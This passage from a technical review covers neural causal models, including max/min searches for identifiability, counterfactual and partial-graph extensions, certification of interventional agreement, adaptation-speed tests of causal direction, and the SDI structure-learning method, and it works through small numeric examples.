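They also prove that an effect is identifiable among neural causal models with a given graph exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with that graph. With a more restricted class of models, an effect can appear identifiable when it isn't. If the networks in the two-variable example were too simple to use the shared noise, every model that fitted the data would give 0.8, and the effect would appear identifiable. The theorem rules this out for sufficiently flexible networks. In principle, then, training networks can settle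 the same questions as the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for rewriting interventional probabilities in terms of observational ones.

### Pushing the answer up and down

Xia and colleagues train two copies of the model to fit the same data, one while making the queried probability as high as possible and the other while making it as low as possible. If both copies give the same value, the effect is identifiable and that value is the estimate; otherwise, the effect is not identifiable.

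Computing the fit takes more work than in the previous section. Variables with shared noise no longer contribute separate factors to the likelihood. The program draws many values of the shared noise, multiplies the networks' probabilities for each draw, and averages the products. Each copy then minimises a loss with two terms:

Maximum: −log P(data) − λ log P(Y=1 | do(X=1))

Minimum: −log P(data) − λ log(1 − P(Y=1 | do(X=1)))

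The first term is an average over the records. The weight λ starts high, so that the copies move apart early, and then shrinks, so that fitting the data takes priority. In the two-variable example, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the copies would settle at 0.4/(1 + λ) and (0.9 + λ)/(1 + λ). When λ = 1, these are 0.2 and 0.95, which lie outside the true range because both copies fit the data less well than they could. When λ = 0.001, they are 0.3996 and 0.9001.

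When the copies agree, the graph and the data determine the answer, but the graph may still be wrong. In this example, if the user leaves the hidden common cause out of the graph, both copies return 0.8. The true value is 0.5 if a hidden cause produces the whole association, as in model C.

### Tests on eight graphs

Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on data from eight simulated systems. The effect of X on Y is identifiable in four of their graphs: the back-door graph, where all common causes are measured; the front-door graph; the "M" graph; and the "napkin", where neither of the usual adjustment formulas works. The effect isn't identifiable in the remaining four: the "bow" (the two-variable graph above), an extended bow, a "bad M", and the instrumental variable graph. An instrument is a variable that influences X, affects Y only through X, and shares no hidden cause with Y.

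Training lasted 3,000 epochs, or passes through the data, while λ fell from 1 to 0.001. The copies pushed the average effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), up or down. The program classed an effect as identifiable if the gap between the copies was below a threshold of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05.

In the identifiable cases, the gap slowly shrank towards zero, and the classifications became more accurate as training went on. In the other four, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. Accuracy there was high throughout, and perfect for the bow and the instrumental variable graph. The bow is easy to classify because, for binary variables, the range of possible average effects is always exactly 1 wide (from −0.2 to 0.8 in the example), which is hard to confuse with a gap of 0.05.

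For the identifiable graphs, they also compared the neural causal model's estimated effects with those of two other methods. The first, a naive generative model, learned the joint distribution without the graph and used P(Y | X) to estimate P(Y | do(X)). With more samples, it matched the observational data better but still got the effect wrong in every graph except the M, where the two probabilities are equal. The second, WERM, estimates one chosen effect directly by reweighting the data. The neural causal model was competitive with WERM, although it also has to learn the whole joint distribution.

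These were small systems of binary variables, and the program always had the correct graph. The results show that the search can work in practice, but not how often it fails on larger problems or when the gap is narrow.

### Adding experiments and counterfactual questions

The 2021 procedure takes observational data and answers interventional queries. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends it to any mixture of observational and interventional datasets, and to counterfactual queries. Both copies of the model now have to match every dataset. For data from an experiment on X, the program replaces the network for X with the value set in the experiment before comparing the model's samples with the data.

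Combining experimental and observational data can settle questions that neither settles alone. Suppose that in a randomised experiment on the two-variable example, half of the units have Y = 1 when X is set to 0. We want to know what share of the units that naturally have X = 1 would still have had Y = 1 if X had been 0. Units that naturally have X = 0 and Y = 1 make up 10% of the population, so they account for 0.1 of the 0.5. The remaining 0.4 must come from the units that naturally have X = 1, which are half of the population, so the answer is 0.4/0.5 = 80%. The same share of these units actually have Y = 1, so X has no effect on Y among them on average.

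To estimate a counterfactual probability, the program draws the noise and runs the unaltered model. If the result conflicts with the observed facts in the query, it discards the draw. Otherwise, it runs the altered model with the same noise and records the outcome. It repeats this many times and estimates the probability from the recorded outcomes.

The graph also restricts counterfactuals in ways no experiment could check. In an example from the 2022 paper, a casino has three slot machines and predicts from each customer's mood which one they will choose. It gives that machine a 40% chance of paying out, and the other two get 20% and 60%. Customers assigned to a machine at random win 40% of the time on average, the same as customers who choose for themselves. All observational and experimental data on machine choice and winning therefore fit a graph in which choice affects winning and there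 is no hidden common cause. But customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0, which that graph rules out. Xia and colleagues prove that a neural causal model built from a graph also respects all the graph's equality constraints on counterfactuals, and that the procedure remains correct given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

The tests covered 32 settings, which combined four graphs, four queries, and data with or without an experiment on X. The queries were the average effect, the effect among units that received the treatment, and two measures of the part of an effect that doesn't pass through intermediate variables. One version of the model maximised likelihood. The other used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the model's samples from real data while the model learns to make them harder to tell apart.

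The adversarial version was more accurate on average at deciding whether a query was identifiable, and it still worked when one of the measured variables had 16 binary components. The likelihood version failed there because it computes a probability for every possible value, and 16 binary components have 65,536 combinations. For identifiable queries, the adversarial version's estimates were consistently within 0.05 of the true values once it had enough samples.

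### When the search fails

The likelihood version did slightly better than the adversarial one on identifiable queries, but its accuracy dropped sharply on non-identifiable ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may be biased towards calling every query identifiable, which they say can be dangerous because the user then acts on an estimate that the data don't support. The 2021 model, which also maximised likelihood, had performed well on its four non-identifiable graphs, but that success did not carry over to the wider set of queries.

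This method can show that an answer is possible, but it cannot rule one out. If a model fits the data and gives an answer of 0.7, then 0.7 is possible. A model that gives 0.9 may still exist even if no search finds it. Two well-fitted copies that disagree are therefore strong evidence that the data do not determine the answer, while two that agree may only have stopped in the same place. If the two values are reported as a range and either copy stopped early, the range is too narrow and the conclusion looks more certain than it is.

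The weight λ has the opposite effect. A copy that fully optimises its loss always gives an answer at or beyond the true limit, because otherwise switching to the model at the limit would improve both its fit and its answer. Too large a λ therefore makes the range too wide, as in the example above, where λ = 1 gave 0.2 to 0.95. An accurate range requires λ close to zero, but optimisation may not work well there.

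Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, avoid this region by extrapolation. They train separate models with λ set to 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 for the lower limit, and to the negatives of these values for the upper limit. They then fit a straight line to each set of four effects and take its value at λ = 0. Their theorem justifies the straight line by showing that, if the solutions change smoothly, then near λ = 0 the effect changes in proportion to λ and the misfit in proportion to λ². The formula for the two-variable example behaves the same way. Its lower limit is 0.3960 at λ = 0.01 and 0.3922 at λ = 0.02, and the line through these points gives 0.3999 at λ = 0.

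Their loss also differs from the earlier ones. They calculate the probability of every possible combination of values and use the energy distance to measure how far these probabilities are from the observed frequencies. This avoids adversarial training but limits the method to discrete variables with a manageable number of combinations.

In one instrumental variable example with three-valued variables, the true range of the average effect was −0.427 to 0.361. Extrapolation gave −0.430 to 0.363, and the trained models without extrapolation gave roughly −0.450 to 0.388. Zhu and colleagues tuned the training extensively but could not close this gap by training closer to λ = 0.

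They also compared the method with two earlier neural methods, BCCE and NeuralPartialID, and with Autobounds, which turns the problem into polynomial equations and solves it with a conventional algorithm. The table gives the average absolute error of the upper and lower limits over ten simulated datasets per graph. The tests included the instrumental variable graph, one version with a proxy variable, and one with a variable that mediates the effect.

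| Graph | Autobounds | BCCE | NeuralPartialID | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two values | 0 / 0 | 0.135 / 0.087 | 0.105 / 0.159 | 0.020 / 0.011 |
| Instrument, three values | 0 / 0 | 0.154 / 0.125 | 0.191 / 0.162 | 0.018 / 0.010 |
| With proxy | 0.033 / 0.020 | 0.093 / 0.107 | 0.067 / 0.077 | 0.032 / 0.026 |
| With mediator | 0.136 / 0.171 | 0.056 / 0.037 | 0.128 / 0.099 | 0.020 / 0.021 |

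For small problems, the conventional solver is the better choice, since it was exact on both basic instrumental variable tasks. On the other two tasks it didn't fully converge, which left its ranges too wide, but they still contained the true ranges. The neural methods' ranges may instead be too narrow. Their errors are averages of absolute values, which don't show whether the ranges were too wide or too narrow. Extrapolation also removes the margin that a positive λ provides, and its guarantee assumes that each model has reached its best possible loss.

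The errors of the older neural methods, BCCE and NeuralPartialID, probably come from training, because larger networks can represent more models but made both methods less accurate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to unstable adversarial training in BCCE and unstable parameter updates in NeuralPartialID. On one dataset, their method took 330 seconds, BCCE took 84, and NeuralPartialID took 399.

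### When only part of the graph is known

All these methods need a fully specified causal graph, but observational data usually identify only a Markov equivalence class. Two undated manuscripts from the Columbia University laboratory that developed the 2021 and 2022 models extend those models to work with an equivalence class. Both manuscripts use the NeurIPS 2026 conference template.

*Neural Causal Models Under Markov Equivalence*, by Ejaz, Pan and colleagues, assumes no hidden common causes. Each graph in the Markov equivalence class then determines the effect, and the uncertainty comes only from not knowing which graph is right. In the first section, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) was 0.82 for the chain X → Z → Y and 0.5 for its reverse. It is also 0.5 if Z causes both X and Y. These three graphs form the whole class, so the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 0.82.

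With three graphs, one could simply try each of them. Larger classes can contain too many, so the masked neural causal model searches through them during training. As in DCDI, a mask m determines which variables each network uses. An entry mᵢⱼ above zero represents an arrow from variable i to variable j. Four constraints keep the mask within the class:

- An arrow that every graph in the class shares has its entry fixed at 1.
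- Two variables that no graph in the class connects have both entries fixed at 0.
- The graph must have no cycles. The condition for this is tr(eᵐ) − n = 0, where n is the number of variables. The trace of the matrix exponential adds up all the routes that lead from a variable back to itself, and it equals n only if there are none.
- Two arrows must not meet at a variable where the class rules this out. In the chain, X and Y can't both point into Z, so the product of those two mask entries must be zero.

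Training minimises the misfit to the data, plus penalties for breaking the last two constraints and a term that pushes the queried probability up or down. Ejaz and colleagues prove that the solutions to the exact version of this problem are the true lower and upper limits on that probability, assuming that the class is correct and that independences in the data reflect the graph.

The method has two versions. The feedforward version multiplies each input by its mask entry, a number between 0 and 1. An entry such as 0.3 only scales the input down, so during training the model may be a blend of several graphs. The other version uses attention, which lets a network weigh its inputs, and blocks every input that isn't a direct cause. It samples an ordering of the variables and makes all undecided arrows point forward in that ordering, which rules out cycles. Reinforcement learning then favours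 orderings that fit the data, are consistent with the class and give a more extreme answer. Once the search settles on an ordering, the program fixes the graph and continues training the networks.

In tests on four small classes, the attention version recovered the limits almost exactly and was consistently the most accurate. One alternative was to draw three graphs at random from the class and train an ordinary neural causal model on each. Its accuracy depended heavily on the graphs drawn. It is also inherently biased, because a few graphs can only show part of the range. The pretrained estimator Do-PFN was the least accurate, though it was trained on a different kind of data.

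A larger test used a 48-variable network that experts had drawn up for growing malting barley. Ejaz and colleagues generated a million binary records from this graph and asked how setting the variety and the sowing time would affect protein content. The true limits on this effect were about 0.2 apart. In a single run of each method, the attention version found both limits. Drawing five graphs at random gave the right lower limit but missed the upper one by about 0.1. The feedforward version returned the same value for both limits. That value looked plausible because it was inside the true range, but a user would have wrongly concluded that the data determined the effect.

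### Allowing hidden causes as well

The second manuscript, *A Characterization of Latent Variable Causal Models Consistent with Observational Data* by Yang, Ejaz and colleagues, drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. It starts from a partial ancestral graph (PAG), a diagram that represents all the causal graphs, with or without hidden common causes, that imply the same independences among the measured variables. The PAG's edges show which features these graphs share and which remain undetermined.

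The model has one mask for arrows and another for hidden common causes. Each group of variables that might share a hidden cause has its own noise variable, and the second mask determines which noise variables are active. One four-variable example requires 11 noise variables, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of measured variables.

Hidden causes also complicate the constraints. An "inducing path" between two variables can keep them dependent whatever one conditions on, even if there is no arrow or hidden cause between them. Every intermediate variable on such a path has arrowheads pointing into it from both sides and is a direct or indirect cause of one of the endpoints. A graph therefore belongs to the class only if inducing paths connect exactly the pairs that are adjacent in the PAG. It must also have no cycles, and its arrowheads must meet where the PAG requires it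 and not where the PAG forbids it. Yang and colleagues turn these conditions into smooth penalties so training can search over graphs and mechanisms together. They prove that the resulting models can reproduce the counterfactual distributions of every SCM in the class, and that the models' highest and lowest answers are the true limits.

For the two-variable data, dropping the assumption about the graph does not change the range. If Y causes X, or if only a hidden cause connects them, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. This is within the range of 0.4 to 0.9 for the graph where X causes Y and a hidden cause affects both.

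The experiments covered four PAGs with three or four variables. The query was identifiable in two of them and not in the other two, and the estimates were close to the true limits in all four. The program received the correct PAG each time. Yang and colleagues haven't tested the method on large graphs, and it can't yet use interventional data to narrow the class. They leave both matters, which directly affect whether the method is useful in practice, for future work.

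### Using experiments to remove the disagreement

When candidate models disagree, another option is to run experiments that would distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. It starts with a set of models that all fit the observations, finds an intervention on which two of them disagree, performs it on the real system, and discards every model that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining models agree on every allowed intervention within a chosen distance of the observed state, then stops and issues a certificate. If the true model was in the initial set, it can't have been discarded, so all the remaining models correctly predict the results of those interventions.

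The remaining models may have different graphs or mechanisms. The certificate covers only their predictions, which are often all the user needs, and it doesn't require the procedure to have tried every intervention. No amount of observational data could replace the experiments. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from observations will, if a certain one of the candidates is true, have an expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between two candidates.

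The procedure requires intervening repeatedly on one case at a time while holding the noise fixed. This is easy with a computer program or another neural network, but not with a patient who can take or not take a drug only once.

The main experiment examined image classifiers. Each image contained three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to look at, and the correct label depended on whether that digit was at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a classifier could rely on either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when someone edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to use colour.

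To find out which features a classifier used, the procedure started with a set of simplified causal models in which the response to each digit could depend on its size, its colour or both. It then recoloured digits or swapped them for others. It could issue a certificate only if the remaining models' predicted probabilities differed by no more than 0.05 on any allowed edit. On average this took 13.6 edits per image, with a total cost of 4.0. Choosing edits at random, without checking whether the models disagreed about them, raised the total cost to 33.9.

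The set of allowed edits was finite, so the researchers could check every certificate against all of them. The true model was in the initial set for 96% of images, and every certificate for those images was correct in all 1,728 runs. For the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

A harder test used classifiers with an additional pathway for the first digit that none of the candidate models included. The test also allowed interventions that set the classifier's internal signal for this digit directly. Because of the additional pathway, changing this signal had no effect on the output. The candidates all predicted that it would, and because they agreed, the procedure had no basis for selecting this intervention. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of these runs ended in a wrong certificate, and the procedure gave no indication of the error.

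The maximum-minimum search is vulnerable in the same way, since its two copies share any mistakes in the graph. Interventional data can expose these mistakes if some of the experiments are chosen regardless of where the candidates disagree. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates, and a procedure that chose all its interventions at random rejected the set of candidates in 97% of runs.

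## Speed of adaptation as a test of causal direction

The methods in the last two sections start from a causal graph, or at least an equivalence class of graphs. When the direction of an arrow is unknown, data from before and after an intervention can help determine it. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed a test for two variables that works even if the learner doesn't know which variable the intervention changed. They train two models, one for each direction of the arrow, until both fit the original data equally well. They then retrain both models on a few samples collected after the intervention. The test assumes that the model that adapts faster has the right direction.

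### Why the right model should have less to relearn

Each model splits the joint distribution into a marginal and a conditional. The X → Y model learns p(x) and p(y | x), while the Y → X model learns p(y) and p(x | y). In model A from the first section, X is a fair coin and Y equals X with probability 0.8. Suppose someone loads the coin so that X = 1 with probability 0.9.

| Model | Probability | Before | After |
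|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | P(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X → Y | P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X → Y | P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y → X | P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Y → X | P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Y → X | P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.2 | 0.69 |

The right model has to relearn one number, and the other model has to relearn all three.

The difference grows with the number of categories. If X and Y each have ten categories, a marginal distribution has 9 free parameters, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. A conditional distribution has ten rows of 9 free parameters, or 90 in total, so each model has 99. An intervention on the cause changes only 9 of them in the right model but may change all 99 in the other. With N categories, these counts are N − 1 and N² − 1. Bengio and colleagues argue that the number of samples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters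 it has to relearn. They also prove that if the right model has learned a mechanism perfectly and the intervention does not change that mechanism, the average gradient on its parameters is zero, so retraining tends not to move them.

### Turning speed into a training signal

To measure speed, the program records how well each model predicts each new sample before updating on it. The product of these probabilities is the online likelihood:

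L(X→Y) = Π p(xₜ, yₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the model's parameters when sample t arrives. Early predictions count as much as late ones, so a model that adapts slowly gets a lower total even if it eventually fits just as well.

A single number γ, the structural parameter, encodes the current belief about the direction. The probability that X causes Y is σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)). After each episode of retraining, the program adjusts γ to reduce the regret:

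R = −log[σ(γ) L(X→Y) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(Y→X)]

The gradient of R with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(X→Y) − log L(Y→X). By Bayes' rule, σ(γ + Δ) is the probability of X → Y given the episode's data, so each step moves the belief σ(γ) towards that probability. If the belief is 0.5 and Δ is 2, σ(γ + Δ) is 0.88 and the gradient is −0.38, so gradient descent raises γ. The next episode starts from the original fit with a new intervention.

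In the main experiment, X and Y had ten categories each, and Bengio and colleagues tried 100 interventions on each of 100 original distributions. The model with the correct causal direction adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 samples and then closed, so they kept the episodes short. The belief in the correct direction started at 0.5 and reached 1 within 500 episodes, with either 10 or 100 categories. The method also worked on continuous variables, including pairs with curved relationships. Another version, which used neural networks and a separate belief for each possible arrow, needed 50 to 100 episodes. A later method, SDI, extends the approach to many variables and learns the graph and mechanisms together when the intervention targets are unknown.

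Bengio and colleagues also state that the belief always converges to 1 or 0, depending on which model has the higher log-likelihood on average. Their gradient formula implies that it may not converge to either if the better model varies between episodes. If Δ is 3 in half of the episodes and −2 in the rest, the X → Y model has the higher log-likelihood on average, but the average gradient is zero when the belief is about 0.55, so the belief settles there. This did not arise in their experiments, in which every intervention changed the cause.

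### Distance instead of parameter count

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the parameter count an incomplete explanation. Standard bounds on how fast stochastic gradient descent learns typically do not depend on the number of parameters. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T samples, the expected error is at most

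(‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T)

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the nearest set of parameters that fits the new distribution, c sets the learning rate and B limits the size of the gradients. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. B is the same for both models, so the bounds differ mainly in the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖². An upper bound can't prove which model is faster, but in their experiments a shorter distance did go with faster adaptation.

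For binary variables, this squared distance is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in log-odds. In model A, it gives:

| Intervention | X → Y model (right) | Y → X model (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 with probability 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| Y = 1 with probability 0.9, whatever X is | 13.5 | 8.7 |

The first row follows from Bayes' rule. The log-odds of X given Y equal the log-odds of X plus a term that depends only on p(y | x), so changing p(x) shifts every row of p(x | y) by the same amount. With K categories, the wrong model has K such rows, and each has to move as far as the right model's single marginal. The wrong model may also have to change p(y). Le Priol and colleagues prove that the wrong model's squared distance is always at least K times the right model's.

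In the second row, the wrong model is closer. The right model has to change both of its conditional probabilities to 0.9, and one of them starts at 0.2. The wrong model has to change P(Y=1) to 0.9 and its two conditional probabilities to 0.5, which is three changes instead of two, but they are smaller. In this example, every intervention that makes Y independent of X favours the wrong model, except one that leaves P(Y=1) at 0.5, which gives a tie.

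Le Priol and colleagues show that, in general, the right model is closer only if the new distribution of Y falls within a certain radius of a point that depends on the original distribution. The radius is zero if X and Y were originally independent. Even by parameter count, the wrong model has the advantage here, since with ten categories it changes 9 parameters while the right one changes 90.

The test used 100 random distributions with 20 categories per variable and two ways of generating the mechanisms. The "dense" method makes every set of probabilities equally likely, while the "sparse" method concentrates most of the probability on a few categories of the effect. The last column combines five interventions on the cause with five on the effect.

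| Mechanisms | Cause changed | Effect changed | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Right model faster | Wrong model faster | Right model faster |
| Sparse | Right model slightly faster | No clear winner | No clear winner |

Bengio and colleagues used the dense method, which reveals the direction even without an intervention. The distribution of the effect is an average over many rows, so it tends to be more uniform than that of the cause. With ten categories, the more uniform variable is the cause in only about 1 in 1,000 cases. The sparse method removes this clue. With it, interventions on the effect also produce errors about ten times as large as those from interventions on the cause, and these larger errors hide the useful signal in the average.

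Another experiment contradicted the parameter-count argument. Changing only one row of p(y | x) alters 19 free parameters in the right model and up to 399 in the other, but the right model had no significant advantage. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added a third variable that influences both cause and effect, such as a person's race or gender. As before, the right model was faster when the cause changed, but either could be faster when the effect changed.

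### What the signal responds to

The test's result therefore depends on which variable people tend to intervene on. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (Schwabe, Lange and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of interventions on Y from none to all, while X always caused Y. It used sparse mechanisms, so the original data did not favor either direction on average. When all the interventions were on X, the method of Bengio and colleagues found the right direction. As the share on Y grew, its answer reversed. With equal shares, the probability it assigned to the right direction never came close to 1.

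Results from a simpler model point to a possible reason. The model could learn the distribution of only one variable at a time and could not represent a relationship between X and Y. It still inferred X → Y when most interventions were on X, and Y → X when most were on Y. When X causes Y, an intervention on X changes the distribution of Y by at most as much as that of X, while an intervention on Y does not change the distribution of X. A method can therefore get the right answer without learning any mechanism, by picking the variable whose distribution shifts more as the cause.

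Schwabe and colleagues also tested ENCO (Lippe et al., 2022), which checks whether adding an arrow improves the prediction of a variable that the experimenter did not intervene on. The probability ENCO assigned to the correct direction stayed near 1 throughout. The probability it assigned to the arrow's existence fell gradually, reaching 0.5 only when every intervention was on Y. Schwabe and colleagues attribute this to the two directions not competing in ENCO. But ENCO also uses information about the intervention targets, which the original test does not use.

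The Mechanism Shift Score in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) counts the parts of a model that change instead of timing its adaptation. In model A, an intervention on either variable changes one of the two parts of the right model and both parts of the wrong one, so counting gives the right answer in both cases. The paper proves that the true graph has the lowest score and that, with enough environments that differ in few mechanisms, it is very likely to be the only graph with that score. But detecting such changes reliably may take more samples than a short adaptation episode provides.

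Neither direction is right if a hidden cause produces the whole association, as in model C. Suppose an intervention in model C sets X = 1 with probability 0.9. This case is the second row of the distance table with the variables swapped. The distance is 8.7 for the X → Y model and 13.5 for the Y → X model, so the test would probably favour X → Y, although X has no effect on Y.

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) tries to infer causal direction without interventions. One network learns to predict Y from X, another learns to predict X from Y, and the method picks the direction learned faster as the causal one. It was right in 26 of 30 synthetic tests when both variables were rescaled to the same scale, but in only 6 of 30 without rescaling. It fails on linear relationships with Gaussian noise and on Y = X² plus noise with X symmetric around zero. In the second case, the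 best prediction of X from Y is always zero, which a network learns almost immediately.

### Adapting to an intervention and predicting it

Fast adaptation shows that a model needed little retraining to fit the new data, but the model may still have been unable to predict them. In the first example, a user who knows that X will be 1 in 90% of cases can use the X → Y model to calculate that Y will be 1 in 74% of cases. The incorrect Y → X model predicts that Y will stay at 50%. After retraining on enough samples, both models give 74% and fit the new data equally well.

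The adaptation experiments measured how quickly the models adjusted to an intervention, not how well they predicted its effects in advance. Neither model received any information about the intervention, so both began each episode with the same outdated distribution. Bengio and colleagues say that planning requires predicting the effects of unobserved interventions. Their test could help by identifying the causal direction, after which the X → Y model can predict these effects like any other SCM. But unlike retraining, predicting an intervention's effects also requires knowing which mechanism the intervention replaces.

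Some authors use "adaptation" to mean prediction without retraining. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues that when an agent knows what has changed and must respond without further training, the better it performs, the more accurate its causal model must be. This argument doesn't apply to a network that performs well only after retraining on new data.

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) measured both abilities in simulated systems of 10 and 20 variables. The networks had the same architecture but received different inputs: only a variable's direct causes, its causes and effects, or all other variables. Some networks also trained on interventional data, but the tests used interventions that were absent from the training data. The networks had to predict each variable from the values of others after an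 intervention, which is easier than predicting the whole distribution in advance.

Before retraining, the networks that used both causes and effects had the best average score. However, they could fail badly at predicting the direct causes of the intervention's target, because the target no longer carried information about them. The networks that used only direct causes stayed accurate on these variables. Adaptation speed distinguished these networks much less clearly, since they adapted only slightly faster than other networks with restricted inputs. Among the networks that used all variables, those trained to adapt quickly relearned the changed mechanism faster than the rest, although they had no causal graph, so fast adaptation can also come from training for it.

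## SDI: learning graph and mechanisms together when targets are unknown

The adaptation test compares two complete models, one for each direction of a single arrow. Larger systems have too many candidate graphs to compare this way. With 13 variables, each variable alone has 4,096 possible sets of direct causes. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced Structure Discovery from Interventions (SDI), which gives each variable a single network that works with any of these sets. SDI learns the graph and the mechanisms together, even if nobody recorded which variable each intervention changed. *Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2023) is a revised account of the method.

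SDI assumes that all variables are categorical and measured, with no hidden common causes. Each intervention changes the mechanism of one variable and ends before the next begins. In the experiments, a simulator picked each target at random and replaced its mechanism with a randomly generated one.

### How SDI works

The network for a variable Xᵢ outputs a probability for each category of Xᵢ. As in DCDI, a mask determines the network's inputs. The mask entry cᵢⱼ is 1 if Xⱼ is a direct cause of Xᵢ in the graph under consideration, and 0 otherwise.

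A matrix γ encodes the current probability of each possible arrow in the graph. As in the adaptation test, the probability of an arrow from Xⱼ to Xᵢ is σ(γᵢⱼ), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. To sample a graph, the program includes each arrow independently with its current probability. It cycles through three phases until the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The 2023 version counts the last two phases as one.

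Phase 1 fits the networks to observational data. For each batch of records, the program samples a graph, masks the inputs to match, and adjusts the networks to raise the likelihood. Because the graph keeps changing, each network learns to predict its variable from many sets of inputs. In model A from the first section, X is a fair coin and Y equals X with probability 0.8. The network for Y learns that the probability of Y = 1 is 0.8 when X = 1, 0.2 when X = 0, and 0.5 when X is masked. The network for X learns the same probabilities with X and Y swapped, so this phase favours neither direction. When Ke and colleagues skipped the sampling and trained the networks with all inputs switched on, SDI failed on three-variable graphs that it otherwise recovered.

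Phase 2 begins with an intervention on an unknown target. The program samples graphs from its current beliefs and uses them to compute each variable's average log-likelihood on some of the new data. Ke and colleagues describe the presumed target as the variable whose log-likelihood falls most, but their pseudocode picks the one with the lowest log-likelihood. Suppose X in model A is normally 1 in 10% of cases, and an intervention raises this to 90%. With all beliefs at 0.5, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood) is 1.80 for X and 0.79 for Y, so the program correctly picks X.

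SDI then samples new graphs and more data from the same intervention. It scores each graph by how well the networks predict every variable except the presumed target. Unlike the adaptation test, SDI does not retrain the networks first.

Phase 3 turns the scores into a gradient for each belief:

gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (σ(γᵢⱼ) − cᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ / Σₖ Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

Here cᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the mask entry in the k-th sampled graph, and Lᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the likelihood of the observed values of Xᵢ under that graph. The gradient is the current belief minus the weighted share of sampled graphs that contain the arrow, with more weight on graphs that predict Xᵢ better. Gradient descent therefore moves the belief towards that share.

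For example, suppose an intervention on X in model A produces ten records, and Y equals X in eight of them. The likelihood of the Y values is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 with the arrow from X to Y and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010 without it. If half of the sampled graphs contain the arrow, those graphs get 87% of the weight. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, so the belief in X → Y rises. Ke and colleagues call L a log-likelihood, but the formula only works if L is the likelihood, because logarithms would give the worse graphs more weight.

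Two penalties also affect the beliefs. One favours graphs with few arrows, and the other discourages cycles:

J = Σ cosh(σ(γᵢⱼ) σ(γⱼᵢ)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

The function cosh has its minimum, 1, at zero, so the penalty is smallest when at least one of the two opposite arrows between each pair of variables has a belief of zero. The penalty does not cover longer cycles such as X → Y → Z → X, because Ke and colleagues found that suppressing them was not worth the extra computation. SDI can therefore return a graph with a cycle. Without the penalty, SDI still recovered the test graphs of up to five variables, but it made six errors on a fully connected graph of eight.

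### Why SDI leaves out the target

After an intervention, the target's network describes a mechanism that no longer operates, so including its likelihood would add misleading evidence when updating the beliefs. The table shows the average losses in model A for two interventions, assuming perfectly fitted networks.

| Intervention | Variable predicted | Loss with an arrow into it | Loss without | Effect on the beliefs |
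|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 with probability 0.9 | Y | 0.50 | 0.69 | Raises X → Y (correct) |
| X = 1 with probability 0.9 | X, the target | 0.50 | 0.69 | Would raise Y → X (wrong) |
| Y = 1 with probability 0.9, whatever X is | X | 0.92 | 0.69 | Lowers Y → X (correct) |
| Y = 1 with probability 0.9, whatever X is | Y, the target | 0.92 | 0.69 | Would lower X → Y (wrong) |

A wrong guess about the target can reinforce a wrong graph. When all the beliefs are 0.5, X and Y have equal average losses after either intervention, so the guess is no better than chance. Once the beliefs favour X → Y, the true target has the higher loss, and the program guesses correctly. But if the beliefs favour Y → X, the variable that was not the target has the higher loss after either intervention. The program then leaves out the wrong variable, and the remaining evidence pushes the beliefs further towards Y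 → X.

Model A is an unfavourable case because X is a fair coin. The network for X gives both values a probability of 0.5 when it has no input, so even a large change in how often X is 1 doesn't raise its loss. Most interventions are easier to detect, but Ke and colleagues acknowledge that SDI has no theoretical guarantee of finding the right graph when the targets are unknown. Brouillard and colleagues designed DCDI partly to provide such a guarantee.

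### How well it finds the targets

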